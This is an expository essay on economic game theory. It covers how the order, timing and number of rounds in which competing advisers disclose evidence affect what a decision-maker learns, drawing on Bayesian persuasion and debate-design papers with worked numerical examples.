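So far, the adviser who reports last has also been the last to choose his test. *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders* separates the order of choosing tests from the order of reporting, using the example of a company with a new product. The company must decide whether to use a patent and whether to manufacture by a mature or an advanced process. A university lab runs simulations to inform the first decision, and then a partner factory runs trials to inform the second. The lab always wants the patent used, and the factory always wants the advanced process. Both must submit their test plans before any work starts, so the company can ask for either plan first, although the lab always reports first.

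The paper's numerical example is abstract, but it fits this story. The company wants to get both decisions right. The lab can find out only whether the patent is worth using, and the factory can find out only which process is better. Out of 100 cases:

| | Mature process is better | Advanced process is better |
|---|---|---|
| Patent is worth using | 10 | 20 |
| Patent is not worth using | 40 | 30 |

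The lab most wants the advanced process with the patent. The factory most wants the advanced process without the patent, but it would rather have both than the mature process.

Suppose the lab commits first to recommending the patent in all 30 cases where the patent is worth using and in two-thirds of the 70 where it isn't. In the largest group of these recommendations, about 27 cases, the company should use neither the patent nor the advanced process. It should use both in 20. If the company heard only from the lab, it would choose neither, which is bad for both advisers. But the lab can expect the factory to help by recommending the advanced process whenever that process is better and in three-quarters of the cases where it isn't. This cuts the 27 cases to 20, equal to the number where the company should use both, which is just enough for it to choose both.

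If the factory commits first, it can threaten not to help. It announces that whenever the lab recommends the patent, the factory will recommend the advanced process regardless of its own findings, so its report will give the company no information. The lab's recommendation then has to be convincing by itself. To keep the 40 cases in the bottom left of the table from outweighing the 20 in the top right, the lab can recommend the patent in only half of the cases where it isn't worth using. The company then rejects the patent in more cases, and in those the factory can try for its favourite outcome. The threat is credible because once the lab has given in, the factory has no reason to change its plan.

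In this example, each adviser wants to commit first. The paper points out that the factory could pay the lab to let it go first, which would leave both better off. It also claims that the company is better off when the factory commits first, but this claim isn't well supported. The payoffs it reports for the company when the lab commits first are lower than the company could get by ignoring both advisers and always betting on the most likely state. That can't be right, because a company that responds optimally would never do worse than this.

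The order in which two advisers commit makes no difference if they never cooperate, or if they never disagree about how far to blend other states with the states where they cooperate. This assumes that the way the receiver breaks ties doesn't depend on her beliefs.

The order of commitment also helps explain adviser 1's trouble with the flood wall. Speaking last hurt him because he couldn't commit in advance to how he would use his turn. If he could commit first and still report last, he could commit to staying silent and get the high wall 75% of the time.

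A receiver may also be able to commit. *Information Bargaining* (2025) argues that work on Bayesian persuasion has conflated two of the sender's advantages, having the information and making the first proposal. If the receiver commits first, the sender has to consider whether to meet her demands. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's trial, for example, a judge who could bind herself to convict only on conclusive proof would make the prosecutor's old test useless to him. He would run the perfect test to win the 30% of cases in which the defendant is guilty, and she would learn the truth without hearing from a second adviser.

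## Do advisers reveal more when they speak at once than in turn?

A judge who can't bind herself can still ask both sides to file their test plans on the same day, so that neither sees the other's. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) study this procedure in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*. They keep the main assumptions of their prosecutor example: nobody starts with private information, tests are free, and every test is available. Several senders now choose their tests simultaneously, and the receiver sees all the tests and results. The equilibrium outcomes don't change if each sender sees his own result in private and then decides what to report, as long as he can prove any result he reports.

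### A check on every belief

When advisers speak at once, as when they speak in turn, each can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that each adviser can bring about any outcome more informative than the one the others produce.

To do this, he must be able to make his test depend on theirs. Suppose their tests leave the receiver at a belief of 0.2 or 0.8, and he wants his test to move the belief only when it is 0.8. An independent test can't do this, because a result strong enough to lower 0.8 to 0.5 would also lower 0.2 to about 0.06. Under Bayes's rule, the same evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor in both cases. Gentzkow and Kamenica therefore let senders correlate their tests however they like. This assumption fits senders who all draw on the same pool of studies and each decide in advance how to report the findings.

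With two or more senders, an outcome is then an equilibrium exactly when no sender would gain by splitting any of the receiver's resulting beliefs. If a sender could gain, he would run an extra test to split that belief, so the outcome would not be an equilibrium. If no sender could gain, they can all run the same test in equilibrium. A sender who drops out changes nothing, because the others still run the test, and no sender gains by adding another.

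When both sides in the trial speak at once, one of them would want to reveal more information whenever the judge is uncertain. Her belief can therefore settle only at 0 or 1, so she learns the truth, as she does when they take turns.

When advisers speak at once, every belief they leave the decision-maker with must be one that no adviser wants to change by revealing more. An extra adviser adds another such condition, so if there are already two, adding a third can rule out possible outcomes but can't create new ones. Full revelation always remains possible, because nobody can add information to a belief that is already certain. In the flood-wall example, by contrast, the advisers spoke in turn, and a newcomer who spoke last could make the council's advice worthless.

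### Why more doubt survives in a sequence

A belief has to meet a weaker condition when senders take turns, because an earlier sender knows that later senders would undo some of the splits he could make in it.

In the flood-wall example, when adviser 1 speaks first and adviser 2 last, the council can end at a belief of 2/3 and build the high wall. Adviser 1 would rather have the middle wall, which the council prefers at a belief of 0.6. He could split 2/3 into 0.6 (five times in six) and 1 (one time in six). When the advisers speak at once, adviser 2 can't respond to this split, so it works, and 2/3 can't be part of an equilibrium. When adviser 2 speaks last, he will respond by splitting 0.6 into 0 and 2/3. The council then builds the low wall one time in twelve and the high wall otherwise. Adviser 1 likes the low wall least, so he doesn't split 2/3.

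This difference explains Li and Norman's result that simultaneous advice is never less informative than sequential advice. The result holds for simultaneous *pure-strategy* equilibria, in which no sender randomises, and excludes payoffs that make a sender exactly indifferent. With only two states, the outcomes can be ranked, and every such equilibrium is at least as informative as sequential advice.

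To see why, suppose a sequence leaves the receiver with a belief of 0.2 or 0.8, while a simultaneous equilibrium sometimes leaves her at 0.5. No sender wants to reveal anything more when her belief is 0.5, so later senders in the sequence would leave that belief unchanged. The first sender also prefers 0.5 to an even chance of 0.2 and 0.8, so he would have done better with a test that sometimes produced 0.5 instead. This contradicts the assumption that the sequence ends at 0.2 or 0.8, so no belief in the simultaneous equilibrium can lie between those two values.

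These comparisons apply to the receiver in the model. Li and Norman point out in a 2019 draft that someone with other options might rank the outcomes differently.

### When the comparison fails

The guarantee no longer holds if senders may randomise. Suppose a prosecutor tosses a coin to choose between a strict test and a lenient one. A defence lawyer who chooses at the same time doesn't know which beliefs the judge will end up with, so he can't aim his own test at the beliefs he wants to split. The judge may be left with doubts that the lawyer would otherwise have removed. In 2018, Li and Norman constructed a two-state example in which a simultaneous equilibrium with randomised tests is strictly less informative than the sequential outcome.

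That example was first used to show that adding a second sender who chooses at the same time as the first can reduce what the receiver learns if the two randomise. Adding the same sender at the front of a sequence can't reduce it, so speaking in turn is more informative than speaking at once in that case.

The same argument applies if senders don't randomise but their tests are independent, as when two laboratories each draw their own samples. Hossain and colleagues assume this kind of independence in their Uber and Lyft model. Norman argues that Gentzkow and Kamenica's guarantee about extra senders needs all three of its conditions: simultaneous moves, freely correlated tests and no randomising. Since real experts often can't correlate their errors, I would not put much weight on a general rule that simultaneous advice is better.

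Even without randomisation, the two outcomes may be impossible to rank, as in the engine example. A mechanic for whom missing A is the worse mistake would do better hearing adviser 1 first than having both advisers speak at once and settle on the test for C.

### An equilibrium that every sender dislikes

A simultaneous game can also have many equilibria. Suppose two prosecutors from the same office choose tests simultaneously, both want a conviction, and there is no defence lawyer. The judge again convicts at 0.5. Neither prosecutor wants to split a belief of 0 or any belief of 0.5 or more, so all of these are equilibria:

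| Test that both prosecutors run | Judge's possible beliefs | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| The old test | 0 or 0.5 | 60% |
| A stricter test | 0 or 0.75 | 40% |
| The perfect test | 0 or 1 | 30% |

If both advisers run the perfect test, neither can gain by switching, because the other's test already reveals everything. But both prefer the old test, so if they took turns, the first would run it and the second would add nothing. The simultaneous procedure therefore helps the judge only if the two allies run the perfect test despite preferring the old one.

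Gentzkow and Kamenica concede that this is a "seemingly unappealing prediction". They also show that the problem is general. When one equilibrium is more informative than another, every sender likes the less informative one at least as much. A sender who preferred the more informative one would have supplied the missing information himself.

Hu and Sobel (2019), in *Simultaneous Versus Sequential Disclosure*, give a reason to rule out such equilibria. In the simplest version of their model, all the senders have the same facts, disclosures are ranked by how much they reveal, and only the highest disclosure counts. The receiver always prefers more disclosure. A disclosure is *weakly dominated* if some other disclosure is at least as good for the sender whatever the other senders do, and better in at least one case.

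Suppose the two prosecutors can choose only between no test, the old test and the perfect test. If one prosecutor runs the perfect test, the other's choice makes no difference. If he doesn't, the other gets a conviction 60% of the time with the old test and 30% with the perfect test. The perfect test is therefore weakly dominated, and a prosecutor who thinks his choice might matter has no reason to run it. Hu and Sobel compare him to a voter who thinks only about the case where her vote decides the election.

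Iterated deletion removes dominated disclosures, then any that become dominated as a result, and so on. If no sender is indifferent between any two levels of disclosure, only the equilibrium that the senders like best remains, which is also the one with the least disclosure. Full disclosure survives only if there is no other equilibrium.

This conclusion is less secure when the facts concern more than one topic. An abstract example from Hu and Sobel could describe two division heads who both know about cost overruns in both divisions. Each would most like both overruns to stay hidden. His second choice is that only the other's comes out, his third is that both do, and his last is that only his own does. Neither will disclose his own overrun. But if each expects the other to expose him, each does better to expose the other, and the boss learns about both overruns. Deleting dominated disclosures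 doesn't remove this outcome.

The objection also doesn't apply to senders with exactly opposed interests. Hu and Sobel (2022), in *Getting Permission*, point out that such senders are indifferent between full disclosure and any other equilibrium, so full disclosure survives. Their model can describe Bayesian persuasion, but in most sets of tests, the tests can't all be ranked by how informative they are. Extending the argument to those sets requires an assumption about preferences that Hu and Sobel call restrictive.

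Li and Norman reply that their comparison covers every pure-strategy equilibrium, including whichever one survives the deletions. That is a good defence of the theorem that simultaneous advice is never less informative, but it doesn't show that simultaneous advice is more informative in practice. In the example of the two prosecutors, simultaneous advice loses its advantage once we discard the equilibria the prosecutors dislike. In the flood-wall example, it keeps its advantage because full revelation is the only pure-strategy equilibrium when the advisers speak at once.

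### Five levels of disclosure

In an example from Hu and Sobel's 2019 paper, speaking in turn does much worse than speaking at once, but a better-designed sequence recovers the loss. There are five levels of disclosure, and level 1 is the least a sender can disclose. From best to worst, sender 1 ranks them 2, 4, 1, 5, 3, and sender 2 ranks them 1, 3, 2, 5, 4.

The 2022 article suggests how these erratic-looking rankings could arise. The levels might be projects that a manager can carry out only with one adviser's support. A bigger project may create more total value but divide it differently between the advisers.

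If the senders disclose simultaneously, one of them objects to every level except the last:

| Highest disclosure | Who would raise it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sender 1, to 2 |
| 2 | Sender 2, to 3 |
| 3 | Sender 1, to 4 |
| 4 | Sender 2, to 5 |
| 5 | Nobody |

So the receiver gets level 5, although both senders rank it fourth out of five. This is the only equilibrium, and the objection about dominated disclosures doesn't apply.

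If they speak in turn, the first sender has to predict how the second will respond to each opening disclosure:

| Opening disclosure | Final level if sender 1 opens | Final level if sender 2 opens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Sender 1 would like to end at 2, but if he discloses 2, sender 2 will raise the disclosure to 3, the outcome sender 1 likes least. So sender 1 opens with 1, and the receiver learns as little as possible. If sender 2 opens, the best he can get is 2.

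The receiver can improve on this by promising sender 1 that she won't consult sender 2 once she has level 4. Sender 1 then discloses 4, his second choice. That is the most she can get if she visits each sender at most once.

To get level 5, the decision-maker asks sender 1, then sender 2, then sender 1 again, and promises to stop if sender 2 discloses 3. If sender 1 opens with 3 or less, sender 2 discloses 3 and ends the process. If sender 2 instead left the level at 1 or 2, sender 1 would use his second turn to settle on 2, which sender 2 likes less than 3. If sender 1 opens with 4, sender 2 raises it to 5, because 4 is the level sender 2 likes least. Sender 1 therefore chooses between 3 and 5, and he prefers 5.

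Both the return visit and the promise are necessary. Sender 2 could safely leave the level at 1 if there were no return visit. Without the promise, sender 2 would expect sender 1 to raise 3 to 4, so he would settle for 2, and sender 1 would get his favourite level by opening low.

### Designing a sequence

Hu and Sobel prove that when disclosures are ordered and senders are never indifferent, no sequential procedure of this kind beats the equilibrium that survives in the simultaneous game, but a well-designed one can match it. Their 2019 procedure requires the receiver to know a lot about the senders' preferences. The procedure in the 2022 article uses only the receiver's ranking of the projects. The receiver first asks each sender in turn for the project she ranks highest. If both refuse, she asks again and accepts either of her top two, then any of her top three, and so on.

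In the five-level example, she first accepts only level 5. We can work backwards to see what a refusal would lead to:

- If she gets down to accepting level 2, sender 1 gives her 2 immediately.
- When she will accept 3 or more, sender 2 would therefore disclose 3 if asked. Sender 1, who speaks first, discloses 4 to prevent this.
- When she will accept 4 or more, sender 1 again discloses 4 before sender 2 can make it 5.
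- In the opening round, sender 2 therefore knows that refusing level 5 will leave him with 4, his least favourite. He discloses 5.

The receiver still has to keep her promise to stop when a sender meets her current demand, and the senders have to know each other's preferences and think several rounds ahead. If the senders disclose simultaneously, the receiver doesn't have to design a sequence. But Hu and Sobel note that a sequence may be cheaper if consultations cost money, since the first sender can disclose everything the receiver will learn.

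Speaking in turn can occasionally reveal more than speaking at once if a sender is indifferent between certain outcomes. In another of their examples, the possible levels of disclosure are none, some, more and all. Sender 1 prefers none, then more, then all, then some. Sender 2 is indifferent between none and some, and between more and all, but prefers the first pair to the second. If sender 1 speaks first, one equilibrium has sender 2 answering "none" with "some" and "more" with "all". Sender 1 therefore opens with "more" to avoid "some", and sender 2 then reveals the rest. In the simultaneous game, deleting dominated disclosures rules out that result. The advantage is fragile because sender 2 has no positive reason to respond as sender 1 expects.

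The manager would gain more from limiting which projects the advisers may support. Suppose every adviser's favourite is a middling project, and one adviser prefers the manager's favourite to doing nothing. If the advisers can choose freely, they support the middling project whether they speak at once or in turn. If the manager rules that project out, that one adviser supports the manager's favourite.

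### Choosing advisers so that order doesn't matter

The receiver could choose advisers who meet Li and Norman's condition for full revelation, instead of designing the procedure. The condition requires at least one adviser to prefer the truth at each uncertain corner belief, though it need not be the same adviser each time. It does not depend on who replies to whom, so it applies whether advisers speak in turn, simultaneously without randomising, or in a combination of the two.

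In the flood wall example, whether the condition holds also depends on how the council breaks ties. The uncertain corner beliefs are 1/3 and 2/3. If the council builds the middle wall at both, adviser 2 would rather it learned the truth, and the condition holds. If it builds the high wall at 2/3, both advisers would rather leave its belief there than risk the low wall, so the condition fails. Ties go to the last speaker, so swapping the advisers changes what the council builds at 2/3. The same two advisers can therefore reveal everything in one order but not in the other.

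Suppose the council also consults a taxpayers' group that likes the low wall best and the high wall least. If the council would build the high wall at 2/3, the group wants the truth revealed, because one time in three it will then get the low wall. Adviser 2 still wants the truth revealed whenever the council would build the middle wall, and at 1/3 both original advisers want it revealed if the council would build the low wall. Somebody now prefers the truth at each uncertain corner belief, however the council breaks ties, so the council learns the truth whatever order the three advisers speak in.

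## Is one reply enough, or are further rounds useful?

So far each adviser has spoken only once, except where Hu and Sobel's receiver goes back to the first sender. Real exchanges often last longer. The economists in the Harvard case exchanged rebuttals, and a town council could let its flood-wall advisers argue for as many rounds as they liked. Whether the council would learn more from the extra rounds depends on what kept the advisers from saying everything in the first.

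### Only the last turn counts

In Li and Norman's model, each sender can run any test he likes, and everyone knows what everyone else wants. Li and Norman prove that under these conditions, removing all of a sender's turns except his last doesn't change the stable beliefs. For example, if three senders speak in the order 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, the stable beliefs are the same as in the order 1, 3, 2.

In the three-wall example with a prior of 1/2, suppose adviser 1 opens and the council keeps adding turns:

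| Order of turns | Turns that matter | Chance of a high wall | Council's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 75% | 2.25 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 50% | 3 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 75% | 2.25 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 50% | 3 |

Giving adviser 1 a rebuttal raises the council's payoff to 3, and letting adviser 2 answer the rebuttal lowers it again. The council would also get 3 by hearing adviser 2 once and then adviser 1 once, so a council that tried only the first change might credit rebuttals with a gain it could get without them.

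Holding information back until a later turn doesn't protect a sender from a damaging reply, because in equilibrium his rivals foresee what he will disclose and can respond to it anyway. He may also want to see their tests before choosing his own, but he can do that in his last turn. Since one turn has room for any amount of information, he doesn't need an earlier one.

The proof uses the backward method for finding stable beliefs. In the order 1, 2, 1, we start with adviser 1's final turn and strike out every belief he would want to split. Adviser 2's turn can only remove more beliefs. At adviser 1's opening turn we strike out nothing, because he would not split any of the remaining beliefs at his final turn, and he now has fewer beliefs to split them onto.

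The opening turn is an exception, because with three or more states the opener may have several ways to split the prior onto the stable beliefs. In the engine example, adviser 2 gets −1/3 when he speaks after adviser 1. If adviser 2 can also speak first, in the order 2, 1, 2, he opens with his test for C and gets 2/3, while adviser 1 drops from 2/3 to −1/3.

To benefit from an opening turn, Adviser 2 must also keep his later one. In the flood-wall example, he would lose by swapping the last turn for the first, and an additional opening turn would not help him because the river has only two possible states. Li and Norman compare the opener's advantage to agenda-setting in politics and note that the decision-maker may benefit from having the right adviser open.

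Li and Norman think the reasons for several rounds of rebuttal in court must lie in what their model leaves out, namely private information and limits on how much a single argument can convey.

### Five reports and time for two

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a limit of this sort in *Debates and Decisions*. In one example, two friends argue in front of a viewer about which of two television channels is better. An expert has written a report for each of the five weekdays, naming the better channel for that day. Both friends know what is in all five reports, but the viewer doesn't. She wants the channel that is better on most days.

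The friends, A and B, are named after their channels. Each can read out only reports that favour his own channel, and he can't misquote them. If the viewer had time for three reports, she wouldn't need a debate, because she could ask A for three in his favour and choose channel A if he had them and channel B otherwise. But she has time for only two, so she must decide who reads them out, in what order, and which combinations of reports will convince her. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible cases, and Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rules under which she chooses the wrong channel in the fewest of them.

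Suppose only A speaks. If any two reports are enough to convince the viewer, she makes ten mistakes, one for each pair of days that A might have when B has the other three. She makes fewer if she requires either two reports from Monday to Wednesday or the reports from both Thursday and Friday. Whenever A has at least three days, two of them must fall in the same group, so he always wins when he should. He wins wrongly only when he has exactly two days and both are in the same group, which happens in four cases. No rule for a single speaker leads to fewer mistakes.

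If each friend chooses one report without knowing the other's choice, the minimum is five mistakes. One rule that achieves this arranges the days in a circle, with Friday next to Monday, and lets B win only if his day is next to A's. Suppose A has Monday and Tuesday, so B should win. B needs Friday to beat Monday and Wednesday to beat Tuesday, but he has to guess which day A will choose, so he wins only half the time. In ten of the 32 cases, the outcome is right only half the time, so Glazer and Rubinstein count these as five mistakes.

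If B hears A's report before choosing his own, the minimum falls to three. This rule achieves it:

| If A opens with | B wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose channel A is better on Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday. A shouldn't open with Wednesday, because B can win by replying with Thursday. If A opens with Tuesday, B needs Wednesday or Friday to win and has neither, so the viewer rightly chooses channel A. She has heard only one report in A's favour, but she can infer from B's failure to give a winning reply that channel A is also better on Wednesday and Friday, and so on a majority of days. If A had only Tuesday and Wednesday, B could answer Tuesday with Friday or Wednesday with Thursday, so he would rightly win whichever day A opened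 with.

The rule fails in three cases. A wins when he should lose if he has only Monday and Tuesday, or only Wednesday and Thursday, and he loses when he should win if he has exactly Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

The viewer can't do better because of a trade-off. In ten cases A has exactly three days and should win. If only one reply beats an opening, A can win three of those cases with it, but he also wins wrongly when he has only the opening day and the day named in that reply. If two replies beat it, he never wins wrongly, but he can win only one of the ten. The table has two openings with a single winning reply and three with two, so A can win at most 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9 of the ten cases. That leaves one wrongful loss and two wrongful wins, or three errors in total. With fewer single-reply openings, A would lose more cases that he should win, and with three there would already be three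 wrongful wins.

Speaking simultaneously is worse here than taking turns, with a minimum of five mistakes instead of three, because an advocate who can present only one report needs to know what he has to answer. In Bayesian persuasion, by contrast, speaking simultaneously often does well. Letting the viewer decide, after hearing A's opening, whether A or B should read the next report does not reduce the minimum below three.

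### What a reply concedes

All five days count equally, yet in the table Thursday's report beats Wednesday's but not Monday's. A wins if A opens with Monday and B replies with Wednesday, and also wins if the two days are swapped. So we can't say that either Monday or Wednesday makes the stronger argument.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has this feature. Such a rule contains at most eight winning replies, and there are ten pairs of days. So in at least two pairs, neither day is a winning reply when A opens with the other.

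Students at Tel Aviv University also treated equally good replies as unequal. Glazer and Rubinstein asked them to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, against an opponent who had just proved that it had got worse in Bangkok. The students had equally solid evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but time to present only one. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead of Bangkok, 78% of another group of 62 chose Brussels. When the opponent cited Tuesday's report in the television debate, 69% of 58 students chose to answer with Wednesday's report over Thursday's. The surveys were small, and students reported what they would say, not what would persuade them. Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments.

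Glazer and Rubinstein argue that the students' choices need not be a fallacy, even though Manila is no more informative about the world's capitals than Cairo. If everyone expects B to answer Tuesday with Wednesday whenever he can, and he answers with Thursday, he has in effect admitted that Wednesday favours A, though his report is only about Thursday. Glazer and Rubinstein connect this with the philosopher Paul Grice's work on how a remark in conversation can convey more than it would in isolation. They also cite a 1990 model by Fishman and Hagerty, in which a speaker can show only one of several equally informative signals. The listener does best to put the signals in order beforehand and treat each choice as an admission that all the earlier ones were bad.

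The viewer doesn't even have to commit to the rule in the table. Suppose each friend picks the earliest day that wins for him, or the earliest day in his favour if none does. If A opens with Monday and B replies with Tuesday, the probability that channel A is better is 20%, so she has good reason to side with B. If B replies with Wednesday instead, the probability is 75%, so she has good reason to side with A.

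However, this defends the general principle better than it defends the convention that the students seemed to follow. Glazer and Rubinstein describe another equilibrium, which they consider particularly natural. In it, A reads out the earliest day that favours him, B reads out the next day after it that favours B, and the viewer, who treats any day they skip as a concession, makes seven mistakes.

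The listener also makes seven mistakes under a simple rule for the cities, which requires the second speaker to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. She would make only four if she let one side present two cities from the same group and heard no reply. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that we don't see the best reply rule in practice because people need rules they can state in ordinary words. If so, a listener who interprets replies crudely may do better to give both turns to one side than to allow a reply.

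### When one refutation is enough

So far, A and B could only read out reports in their own favour. Suppose A may also make a claim without proving it. He names three days as his, and B wins only if B can produce a report showing that one of them belongs to channel B. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that this procedure never leads to the wrong decision. If A has at least three days, he can name three of them and B will have no such report. If he has fewer, any three days he names must include one of B's.

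The viewer now hears at most one report. More rounds would add nothing, because A's claim covers everything she needs to know and B only has to find one flaw in it. This depends on B knowing all five reports and having the right one available.

Glazer and Rubinstein find a second mistake-free procedure that also needs only one reply. A can't make unproved claims under this procedure, but he may open by reading out a report against himself.

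### Exchanges with no fixed end

In the models so far, everyone knows who will speak last. *Long information design* (Koessler, Laclau and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption. Two senders with opposite interests can disclose information round after round. The receiver acts only after a round in which neither adds anything, like a committee chair who keeps asking whether anyone has more evidence.

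Each sender also controls separate information. A seller can arrange tests of his own product but not of his rival's, so neither seller can reveal the whole truth alone, whereas the prosecutor and the defence lawyer each could. If both senders could, the receiver could learn the truth under any of these procedures.

When each seller can run any test on his own product, Koessler and colleagues find an equilibrium in which at most one seller discloses anything in the first round and no one discloses anything in the second, which ends the exchange. The exchange can go on much longer when the available tests are limited, for example because they sometimes pass a bad product or because the seller has to rely on reviewers who make mistakes. Koessler and colleagues construct an example with limited tests where the number of rounds has no upper limit in any equilibrium.

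Even when the exchange is short, the lack of a deadline changes what the sellers disclose. Suppose each product is either good or bad for a buyer. The favourite's product is good with probability 0.6 and the weaker seller's with probability 0.4. The buyer chooses whichever looks better. If one seller has a fixed last turn, a tie goes to that seller.

The last speaker will try to match whatever his rival has shown. If the weaker seller opens with a test that raises the buyer's belief in his product to *x*, the test succeeds with probability 0.4/*x*, and the favourite then matches it with probability 0.6/*x*. The weaker seller's chance of making the sale is (0.4/*x*) × (1 − 0.6/*x*), which is highest when *x* is 1, so he reveals the truth about his product. If the favourite opens instead, the favourite's chance is (0.6/*x*) × (1 − 0.4/*x*), which is highest when *x* is 0.8, so he chooses a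 test that leaves the buyer with some doubt.

With no deadline, the weaker seller only tries to draw level. He runs a test that leaves the buyer's belief in his product at 0.6 two times in three and at 0 otherwise, and then both sellers stop. Neither wants to try to pull ahead, because a good result would give the other a chance to catch up and a bad one would hand him the sale. The buyer does as follows:

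| Procedure | Chance that the buyer gets a good product |
|---|---|
| No information | 60% |
| No deadline | 60% |
| Favourite first, weaker seller last | 70% |
| Weaker seller first, favourite last | 76% |

Full information would also give her a 76% chance of getting a good product, since both products are bad 24% of the time. The open-ended exchange doesn't improve her chances, because it either leaves the favourite ahead or makes the two products look equally good.

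Koessler and colleagues show that the pattern holds whatever the two priors are. An open-ended exchange leaves the buyer no better off than having no information, and she does best when she hears the favourite last. She also learns more when the sellers disclose simultaneously than when they can continue until both have finished. So a chair who keeps asking for more evidence may learn less than one who announces at the start who will speak last.

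The deadline can be late, but it has to be definite. Koessler and colleagues note that if everyone knows who has the last turn, the senders' payoffs are the same however many rounds come before it, much as in Li and Norman's model. But if an exchange ends at random and each round is very likely to be followed by another, the result is nearly the same as with no deadline.

### When each round costs money

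Gul and Pesendorfer (2012), in *The War of Information*, study a political campaign in which two parties with opposing interests pay to inform voters. The campaign continues until both parties stop providing information. A party that is ahead has no reason to pay for more, since it would win if the campaign stopped. The party that is behind keeps the campaign going until its chance of catching up no longer justifies the cost.

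Extra rounds therefore happen only when a party thinks they are worth paying for, and voters may have preferred more or fewer. Gul and Pesendorfer find that each party's information is worth more to voters when the other party supplies information too. Voters may even benefit if campaigning becomes more expensive for the party with the advantage.

If one party has private information, voters can also learn from its willingness to continue. Gul and Pesendorfer find a level of belief at which the informed party's decision to keep campaigning cancels out other bad news about it. If rebuttals were free, voters would learn less about a party's confidence from its decision to use one.

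### What could justify another round

An adviser who can get only part of his case across in one turn can use a second turn for the rest, but a longer first turn could serve the same purpose. The television viewer, for example, could have avoided every mistake by hearing three reports from one side. A separate round of replies is more useful when it lets an adviser pick out the weak point in a claim he has already heard.

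A better reason to spread the evidence over several rounds is that the available tests may be limited. Ni and colleagues observe that even a sender with no rival may do better by running several feasible tests in sequence and choosing each one based on the earlier results. An opponent who can run only imperfect tests may also need several attempts to check a claim. The receiver won't necessarily gain from the extra rounds, since the sender picks each test to suit himself.

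Repetition can also help if the decision-maker under-reacts to evidence, as in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*. Suppose a judge moves only halfway from her current belief to the correct one. Conclusive proof of guilt would raise her probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.65, and a second conclusive test would raise it to 0.825.

Private information may best explain the exchange between the Harvard economists. Each could choose from many statistical models, and neither could be sure which one the other would defend. Answering every possible choice in an opening report would have wasted the court's time. Once the reports were in, each could reply to the choices the other had actually made. A further round would be useful if those replies contained new analysis for the other side to check, but if they only repeated the original reports, it would mainly change who had the last word.

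## Can a later speaker expose evidence that an earlier one withheld?

Advisers with verifiable evidence can withhold it, whereas those who persuade with experiments can't hide a result. For example, a lawyer who finds an awkward letter in his client's files may prefer not to disclose it, but a later speaker may bring it out in reply.

### When silence gives a sender away

Sometimes the receiver doesn't need a reply. Suppose a seller has an inspection report that grades his car from 1 to 5, and the buyer knows he has it. A seller with a 5 will show it, so the buyer can infer from silence that the grade is 4 or lower. A seller with a 4 then does better to show his report too, as do sellers with a 3 or a 2. Only a seller with a 1 gains nothing by showing his. Economists call this *unravelling*. It happens because the buyer assumes the worst about whatever she doesn't see, but to do that she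 has to know which way the seller wants to sway her.

The judge also has to know that the report exists. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies senders who may have no evidence and can't prove that they have none. Suppose a prosecutor has an even chance of holding a forensic report. The report is equally likely to put the probability of guilt at any value from 0 to 100%, and without it the judge would estimate 50%. If the prosecutor wants the judge's estimate to be as high as possible, he shows any report above about 41% and hides the rest.

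At that cut-off, the prosecutor is silent in about 71 cases out of 100. In 50 of them he has no report, and the judge's belief should stay at 50%. In the other 21 or so he is hiding a report, and the hidden reports average about 21%. The weighted average is 41%, so a prosecutor with a 41% report gains nothing by hiding it. If showing a report is as great a burden to him as losing ten percentage points of the judge's belief, the cut-off rises to about 52%.

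### Refutation as a substitute for proof

A second speaker who knows the same facts can make up for a lack of evidence. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) studies informed speakers who address a decision-maker in turn and can prove only some of what they know. Lipman and Seppi look for rules of inference that lead her to the truth even if she knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If she knows only that their preferences conflict, she needs surprisingly little proof to apply such rules, because some speaker will always want to correct a mistaken inference.

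In a boundary dispute, for example, the true line between two gardens runs along an oak, a ditch or a wall. Adam and Ben both know which, but the arbitrator doesn't. Adam wants the line at the wall or, failing that, at the ditch, and Ben wants the reverse. Each has time to show one old photograph, which can rule out either false line but can't show which of the remaining two is right.

If the arbitrator hears only Adam, she can't tell whether the true line is the ditch or the wall, even if she knows what he wants. In either case, he can show her the photograph that rules out the oak.

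If Ben can answer Adam, the arbitrator believes Adam's claim unless Ben's photograph rules it out, in which case she believes whichever remaining line Ben names. If the true line is the ditch and Adam claims the wall, Ben rules out the wall and names the oak, which the arbitrator accepts. Adam would have done better to claim the ditch, because no photograph rules it out. The same reasoning applies if either of the other two lines is the true one. Whenever Adam makes a false claim in his own favour, Ben can replace it with a line at least as bad for Adam as the truth. Adam therefore tells the truth, and the arbitrator finds the right line without seeing any photographs.

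Ben only has to prove that Adam's claim is wrong, not where the line is. Similarly, in Glazer and Rubinstein's television debate, one report could refute a claim about three days. The arbitrator also doesn't need to know whether Adam prefers the oak or the wall, as long as Ben wants the opposite. The car buyer, by contrast, had to know which grades the seller would want to hide.

As in the television debate, the order matters because Ben can't choose his one photograph well until he has heard Adam's claim. Some courts bar new evidence in reply, and that rule would stop the procedure from working unless it made an exception for evidence that refutes an earlier claim.

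In an earlier working paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, Lipman and Seppi (1992) give trials, lobbying, political debates and corporate proxy contests as settings where people try to communicate private information in this way. In all of them, a later speaker has a reason to correct an earlier one only if the two want different outcomes. If Ben also wanted the line at the wall, he would let Adam's false claim stand.

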